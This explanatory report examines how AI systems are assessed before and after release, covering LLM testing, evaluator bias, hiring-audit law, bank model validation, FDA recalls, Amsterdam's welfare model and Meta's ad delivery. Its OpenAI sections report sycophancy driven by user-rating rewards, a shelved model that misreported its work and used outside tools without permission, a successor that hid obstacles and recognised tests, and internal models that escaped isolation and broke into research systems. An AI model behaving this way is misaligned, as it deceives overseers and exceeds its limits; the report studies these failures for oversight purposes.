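The loan model always gives the same application the same score, but a language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly when asked again. Nirujan and colleagues point out that traditional safety standards, such as those for railways and industrial control systems, largely assume that a system behaves the same way each time.

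Suppose the bank asks 100 questions once each and passes the model if at most two answers are wrong. A model with a 2% chance of getting each answer wrong, the most the bank wants to allow, will fail about 32% of the time. A model with a 4% chance will still pass about 23% of the time. Rerunning the loan model's fairness check on the same data gained a team nothing, but here the model generates new answers on each run. A team that runs the test three times and reports the best result will pass the worse model about 55% of the time.

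Asking each question many times gives a better estimate and separates two problems that look the same in a single run. An average error rate of 4% could mean that the model always gets the same four questions wrong, in which case the bank can send those to staff. It could also mean that the model gets every question wrong one time in 25, in which case filtering by topic won't help.

A model can pass every test and still make many errors in use. If it gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 tries. If the assistant answers 50,000 questions a month, that 1% is 500 dangerous answers. The bank therefore needs different limits for different mistakes, since it could tolerate clumsy sentences at a rate that would be unacceptable for wrong advice about debt.

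### Language models as evaluators

If the bank asks each of its 300 questions ten times, staff must grade 3,000 answers for every new version. Many teams therefore give the job to another language model. They give it the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and it grades the answer or picks the better of two.

Bena and colleagues (2026) found that a language model used as an evaluator changed its judgments when they reordered equivalent inputs. A reliable evaluator would have reached the same judgments, since the content had not changed.

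An effect like this could decide whether the bank accepts an update. Suppose the evaluator compares the old and new versions' answers to 100 questions. On 60 questions, the order of the answers doesn't affect its choice, and it picks each version 30 times. On the other 40, it picks whichever answer comes first. The new version then wins 70 to 30 if its answers always come first, and loses 70 to 30 if they always come second.

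The bank can run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the evaluator picks the same answer twice. In this example, the result would be 30 wins each and 40 undecided comparisons, and staff could grade those 40 themselves. Running both orders removes the effect of order but not other faults. If the evaluator tends to pick long, confident answers, it will do so in either order. Staff should grade a random sample without seeing the evaluator's choices. They should repeat this whenever the evaluator changes, because it is probably a supplied model too.

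### The GPT-4o update

Unlike its customers, the supplier can stop a faulty model and train a different one. OpenAI failed to do so in April 2025, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail.

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

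The update went through several checks before release:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and false statements more to follow overall progress than to block launches.
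- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". Others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style.

No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The results were good but a few people were uneasy, and managers had to decide whether to launch the update. They launched it because users had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

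The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it and the training both relied partly on users' thumbs-up clicks, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. Comparing the hospital algorithm's predictions with actual costs would have been a poor check for the same reason. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model against a different standard, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that this document already discouraged sycophancy.

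OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its release process, promising to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for users, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

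OpenAI's managers could have stopped this release, but they had no rule that made the testers' warning a reason to do so. Such a rule is more important given the pressure to launch that practitioners describe at other companies. Withdrawing the update limited the harm to about five days, but OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in that time.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

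OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

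Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the scrapped model was worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a fairly high standard. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model.

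OpenAI gave up a more capable model weeks before its launch, so its checks can clearly stop a release. The case also suggests that the 2025 promise had some effect, because deception went from something OpenAI tracked to one of the reasons for blocking a launch. But the people who decide whether to stop a release work for the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, an internal group recommends safeguards, leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

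OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after saying it would concentrate on making future models safer. SecureBio had received access to the model on 26 October and reported its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent changed versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, after tests showed that it had become easier to trick into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, describes isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and adding further protections for the public. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

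*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though perhaps to a smaller degree. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

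Nobody can measure the harm that OpenAI avoided by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the public never used it. Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, so the benefit was at most the extra harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done compared with GPT-6 Astra over those seven weeks, plus any extra harm compared with the model that eventually replaced it.

A release gate also cannot prevent harm during development. In its October policy paper, OpenAI describes how models running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. No customer had access to those models through a product, and a check just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins.

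OpenAI now argues for earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the shelving, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that uses reward signals) on their most advanced models. A developer that followed this proposal would have to be ready to stop or change the training itself.

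## What happens when the law requires an assessment?

OpenAI's proposal would make developers justify a training run before continuing it. Existing rules call for assessments at other points. New York City makes employers publish audits of hiring software. US bank regulators expect independent experts to challenge a bank's models, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. The EU's AI Act covers the most of the development process, starting with the training data. Researchers have learned most about New York's law, which requires the least of developers.

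### An audit with no pass mark

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for these employers: having an independent auditor test the tool every year, posting a summary of the results on their website, and telling candidates that they use it. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

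The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, another name for the disparate impact measure. It is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for women. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires these calculations for each category of sex and race that employers report to the federal employment regulator.

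Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 must publish that number but doesn't have to improve it, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law's duties fall only on employers, most of which lease their tools. They usually can't change the model themselves, and the law doesn't require the vendor that trained it to do so.

Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the tool. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 30/70, or 0.43, which the audit would not show.

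### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

That is 5%, but the other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human judgment. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how employers make their hiring decisions.

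An employer without a visible audit might also use no such tool, be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether, which benefits applicants only if the recruiters who replace the software treat them more fairly.

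Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, but employers with poor results had a reason not to publish. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise withholding a poor audit, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and the published audit could be evidence in it.

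*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) looked at a later and larger collection, and its results were less favorable. It found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. Part of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. An audit reports many ratios, so many audits can contain a low one even if low ratios are rare.

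Missing data make even these figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 50 people who didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the impact ratio for women would fall from 0.75 to 0.56. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.19. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges and found that, under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.80. When they assumed instead that the people with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

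Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable estimates, but most of the ratios Wright and colleagues found missing for this reason were for Indigenous groups. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random number generator. Readers can learn nothing about the hiring tool from such an audit, which comes close to symbolic compliance.

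### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

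All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could find employers that should have published one but hadn't. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, write that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check that annual audits are up to date and to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

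The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it would put little direct pressure on vendors to build fairer tools, because the law still doesn't set a minimum score for passing an audit.

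### Experts who can challenge a bank's model

US bank regulators ask banks to examine how their models were built, but don't require them to publish the results. The regulators set out this approach in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

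The guidance calls for "effective challenge" from development through monitoring. The people who challenge a model need the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. Many responsible-AI teams lack that influence.

For the bank's loan model, validation would have three parts:

- Conceptual soundness covers the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. Validators could ask why the training data contain no outcomes for refused applicants, or whether someone who pays a few days late is really a bad borrower.
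- Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did, for example by running the model on loans from earlier years.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether new kinds of customers or a change in the economy have made the model less reliable.

If validators find a serious fault, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. In an emergency the bank can use a model earlier, but should then limit its use or monitor it more closely. The bank should also validate models it buys, even though a vendor may refuse to reveal the code or data.

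This process could expose the causes of the loan model's unfairness, but validators might not look for them because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". When the model refuses creditworthy people in group B, the bank loses some profit, while the applicants may lose the chance to buy a car or start a business. A validator who follows the definition closely will focus on the bank's loss.

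The guidance isn't binding either. It says that regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it covers the loan model but not the assistant that answers borrowers' questions. Regulators plan to request information about the excluded systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

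The regulators say they based the revision on 15 years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry. These people have seen many models, so their judgment about whether validation works deserves some weight. But we can't tell from it how many models validators have changed, or whether borrowers were better off as a result.

### Permission to sell a medical device

The FDA can keep a medical device off the US market, a stronger power than New York City or the bank regulators use over models. How much a developer must do to get permission depends on the route. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, where the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device can go through the De Novo process, where the company must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison to an existing product.

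*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that the 510(k) process can pass gaps in evidence from one product to the next. If device C resembles device B, and B resembled device A, the FDA may clear all three without rigorously testing any of them in a clinical study. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for half of the AI devices they examined. For another quarter, the documents stated that no such study had been done. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Fewer than a third included results by sex, so a device can reach hospitals without any published comparison of its errors in men and women.

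In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether untested devices have more problems later. In November 2024 they matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices, but only about 3% of the AI devices were recalled in their first year.

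The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If manufacturers recalled 4% of validated devices, for example, they would recall about 10% of the others. Lee and colleagues adjusted this estimate for manufacturer type, medical specialty, and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020. Manufacturer type was even more strongly associated with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

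### Why the recall figures don't establish a cause

Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that, among 903 devices, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were just software. A company may recall a scanner because of a faulty part that no test of its AI would have found.

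Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. An invented example shows how hardware alone could produce such a gap. Suppose a clinical study makes no difference, and manufacturers recall 2% of software-only devices and 12% of devices with hardware:

| | Software only | With hardware | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
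| 100 devices with a clinical study | 90 | 10 | 3% |
| 100 devices without one | 40 | 60 | 8% |

The result is close to the real figures, although the studies in this example prevented no recalls at all.

Ren and colleagues then adjusted for hardware and many other features. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The risk without a study was now about a third higher, down from a threefold gap before the adjustment, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely (1.6% to 16.8% without a study and 1.2% to 12.7% with one).

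Their estimate may be too low, though, because they also controlled for problems reported after release, such as people using a device in ways its maker hadn't expected. If poor testing leads to these problems and the problems lead to recalls, controlling for them leaves part of the harm done by poor testing out of the estimate.

A recall also requires someone to notice a fault. A device used in a thousand hospitals has more users to find its faults than a device used in ten, which might partly explain the high numbers for listed companies. Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that investors push these companies to launch quickly. A rule requiring clinical tests from a fixed date could provide better evidence, since researchers could compare similar devices cleared just before and just after that date.

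### Duties that start with the data

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the loan model. Its duties for the company that develops such a system extend across the lifecycle:

- Data: the training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the developer must examine them for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination.
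- Design: the system must be suitably accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee it and override its output.
- Logging: the system must automatically record events while it runs.
- Monitoring: the developer must collect and analyse information about how the system performs after release.

The duty on data would require the bank to consider, long before it trained the model, how to handle the missing outcomes for refused applicants. But "sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold, so two competent developers could disagree about whether the bank's data qualify.

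These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can measure what they achieve. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The bank has less time than the dates suggest, because it is already making many of the loans it would use to train a model for 2028.

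### What each design can change

| Design | What it asks of developers | Who can insist on a change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Local Law 144) | Nothing, unless the employer built the tool | Nobody under this law | In force, with the city promising closer checks |
| Independent validation (SR 26-2) | To defend the design, data and assumptions | Validators, if the bank gives them the authority | Revised in April 2026, not binding |
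| Permission before sale (FDA) | Evidence about the product, often only that it matches an older one | The FDA, before sale | In force |
| Lifecycle duties (EU AI Act) | Suitable data, oversight, logs and monitoring | Regulators, once the duties apply | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |

Disclosure lets people outside the company see a result, but someone else has to act on it. Validators can find out why a model is unfair and have it rebuilt, but the public can't tell whether they did. Requiring permission before sale gives a company the strongest reason to produce evidence, but much of that reason disappears once the product is on the market. Lifecycle duties cover both periods, but they give developers more work and regulators more judgments to check. None of these four approaches sets a numerical limit on unfairness for a particular system, whereas Meta's settlement with the US Justice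 Department set one for the company's adverts.

A government could combine these designs. New York can't easily regulate a vendor based elsewhere, but it could bar employers from using a hiring tool unless the vendor gives an independent auditor access to its training data and corrects any faults the auditor finds. Some vendors might withdraw from the city. The others would have to change how they develop their models, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

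## Do systems that pass assessment do less harm in use?

A law that requires assessments is worth its cost only if assessed systems hurt fewer people than they otherwise would. Most of the evidence concerns things that are easier to measure. Suppose the bank repairs its loan model, and version 13 passes the fairness check that version 12 failed. Four findings would count in its favour, from weakest to strongest:

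- Better test scores: on stored data, the gap between the groups' true positive rates is smaller.
- Better behaviour in use: the gap is also smaller among people who apply after the release.
- Less harm to people: fewer creditworthy people in group B go without a loan, and no more borrowers than before fall into debt they can't repay.
- A comparison that shows the cause: harm falls further at this bank than at similar banks without the check, so a stronger economy can't explain the whole fall.

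Researchers can also run a good comparison using only test scores, which shows what improved the scores but not whether anyone benefited. Many repairs are tested only this way. For example, researchers changed the outcome that a health algorithm predicted and found that it selected more Black patients, but they tested the change only on stored data.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a repaired model on real people, as the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes in its analysis *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city built the model, Smart Check, to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation, a first screening that staff had done by hand. It wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers.

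The model couldn't reject applicants, but flagging them for investigation could still harm them. Investigators could ask for their bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, and some people have found such investigations traumatising.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine. Like the pneumonia model described earlier, it adds up visible effects, so staff could see why a score was high. It used 15 features, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some might act as stand-ins for them. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

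The training data had more serious problems. The records came from past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice the caseworkers had, and the city admitted that the labeling left room for subjective judgment. More than half of the records were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

### What the published error rates imply

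In the loan example, a positive prediction led to a loan. Here it leads to an investigation, so a false positive is a person whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
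| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch people on the first three measures and against Dutch people on the last. The groups' base rates explain how this can happen, and the table contains enough information to recover them. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that didn't merit investigation:

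- Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53%, so 47% merited investigation.
- Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40%, so 60% merited investigation.

These rates are close to those in the training data and far above 7%, so they don't describe ordinary applicants. They also depend on staff's judgments about who deserved investigation. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference in base rates comes from that bias.

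The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. But with these base rates, equalising the false positive share would still leave innocent non-Dutch people nearly a third more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch people. If the non-Dutch false positive share fell to 13.7%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would be 13.7 ÷ 40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch people.

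### The repair and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch people slightly less often than Dutch people. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

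The developers then reweighted the training data. Among people who merited investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality, and among people who didn't, they gave more weight to those with a non-Western one. After retraining, the two nationality groups had almost the same false positive share, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the developers hadn't tried to close.

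Compared with the caseworkers, the repaired model now looked substantially fairer. For three months in 2023, the city used it to screen every incoming application, this time with real consequences. The results were bad:

- Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.
- Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias.
- The city mostly investigated more people, and its investigations were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

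In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation shows how far off it could have been. Suppose half of the training records merited investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and that applications of each kind otherwise looked the same in both sets. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application merits investigation, or odds of 1.27 to 1. In live use, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a 9% chance. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. The true figure may differ, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may not be the share that merited investigation.

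Raising the threshold would have been an easy late fix, but it might not have removed the new biases, which are harder to explain. If applicants in 2023 differed from those in the older data, the weights chosen to cancel the old bias may have overcorrected. Some of the change could also be due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and shared only the totals. It couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results for the reweighted model, though the new figures led to substantially the same conclusions.

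### Can one repair narrow every gap?

In Amsterdam, reducing bias on one measure increased it on another. Lighthouse Reports concludes that this will always happen when base rates differ, but that isn't a mathematical law. The impossibility results described earlier show that an imperfect model can't make certain measures equal all at once, though a better model could still shrink every gap.

The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Keep the same base rates and suppose a better model makes half as many mistakes of each kind in both groups:

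| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people | Original model | Half as many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |

All four gaps shrink, though none disappears. The theorems also don't imply that a repair for nationality must make things worse for parents.

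Reweighting mostly moved mistakes from one group to another, so some people gained and others lost. To halve the mistakes, the city would probably have needed better labels or more informative features, which a team that only adjusted weights did not have.

### Was the pilot a gate that worked?

Amsterdam stated its aims beforehand, measured the results on live applications and stopped when the model fell short, as a release gate is supposed to do. The live test caught a failure that tests on stored data had missed. Stopping also kept the city from spending years on a model that did little better than its staff. OpenAI similarly withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update after release.

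But the model harmed the people it wrongly flagged during those three months. The city could have first run the reweighted model on new applications without acting on its flags, while experts checked the results as they had before. This would probably have revealed the low threshold and some of the reversed bias before anyone was investigated unnecessarily.

The pilot also had no comparison group, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have tested whether the model caused more wrongful investigations or whether 2023 was an unusual year.

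The city also had other safeguards. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, describes a process in which one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The entry also lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. Although it marks the tool as out of use, it still describes the model as fairer than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. That description gives the results of the tests on stored data but not the results in use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it shelved the pilot.

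The case is mixed evidence about harm. The pilot measured behaviour in use, and wrongful investigations are close to a direct measure of harm. But after the model was dropped, people went back to a process that had its own biases, so the benefit of dropping the model depends on how it compares with that process.

### How Meta changed who sees housing adverts

Meta repaired a system that stayed in use. In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused the company of discriminating in how it distributed housing adverts on Facebook. The complaint made three allegations:

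- Meta let advertisers use characteristics such as race and religion to decide who could see an advert.
- Meta offered a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and the tool took protected characteristics into account.
- Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on such characteristics when they chose which people in the advertiser's audience would actually see the advert.

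Meta settled and agreed to stop using the tool for housing adverts, remove the targeting options and pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. It also agreed to build a new delivery system, which it later called the Variance Reduction System. If the department had found that system inadequate, the case would have gone back to court.

"Variance" here doesn't have its usual statistical meaning. It is the share of an advert's impressions, or showings, that would have to move between groups to match the advert's eligible audience, meaning the people who fit the advertiser's criteria:

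variance = ½ × Σ | group's share of eligible audience − group's share of this advert's impressions |

The sum covers every group, and Meta weights the eligible audience by how many adverts each person normally sees. Suppose men and women each make up half of that audience, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Meta's engineers reduced this number:

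1. When a user is about to see an advert, the eligible adverts compete in an auction. Each advert's total is its bid plus a score for quality.
2. For each housing advert, the system looks up which groups have seen too few impressions so far. It also uses a numerical summary of the user's activity that leaves out race and gender.
3. One trained controller votes on whether a higher bid would reduce the gender gap, and another does the same for race. If they disagree, the bid isn't raised.
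4. The system multiplies the bid by a fixed number. An increase is large enough to bring the advert to the top about 40% of the time. A second version of the system also lowers the bid when the controllers don't vote to raise it, which sends the advert to the bottom about 85% of the time.
5. After a batch of impressions, the system measures the variance again. Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

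The models that rank adverts stay the same and only the bids change, so this is post-processing. It was still a big engineering project, because Meta had to train new controllers and insert them into an auction that runs every time someone scrolls through the app.

### Meta's online test

Timmaraju and colleagues first tried the system in a simulation and then on live adverts for two weeks, with random assignment to the old or new delivery method. The table shows how much it reduced the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10%:

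| Version | Simulation: gender, race | Live test: gender, race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84%, 51% | 54%, 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92%, 68% | 76%, 54% |

These are relative reductions. If 20% of adverts had been over the limit for race, a 54% reduction would leave about 9% over it.

The live results were worse than the simulated ones in every case. The engineers attribute this to the extra infrastructure needed to serve real users and to a simulator that imitated the auction imperfectly. A company that had tested only in simulation would have overestimated both versions.

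This is stronger evidence than Amsterdam had, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the change. It shows that a late fix can substantially change how a system behaves in use. But Meta ran the test itself and measured success by the quantity it had designed the system to reduce.

### What the independent reviewer could verify

The settlement also set numerical targets. Meta had to keep a certain percentage of housing adverts within a variance of 10%, and a smaller percentage within 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the results for January to April 2024. For adverts with at least 300 impressions, they were:

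| Limit on variance | Adverts that had to meet it | Adverts that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% |

Meta passed, though only narrowly for race, and nearly a fifth of adverts were still outside the 10% limit. It also met all four separate targets for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions.

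Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, produced figures that matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic more than its data. To examine the earlier steps, Guidehouse built an artificial dataset and ran it through Meta's sampling and race estimation. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. It also found that a fault had made some audience samples too small in early January, and that Meta had omitted some adverts with more than one label from its calculations. None of these problems was large enough to change the verdict.

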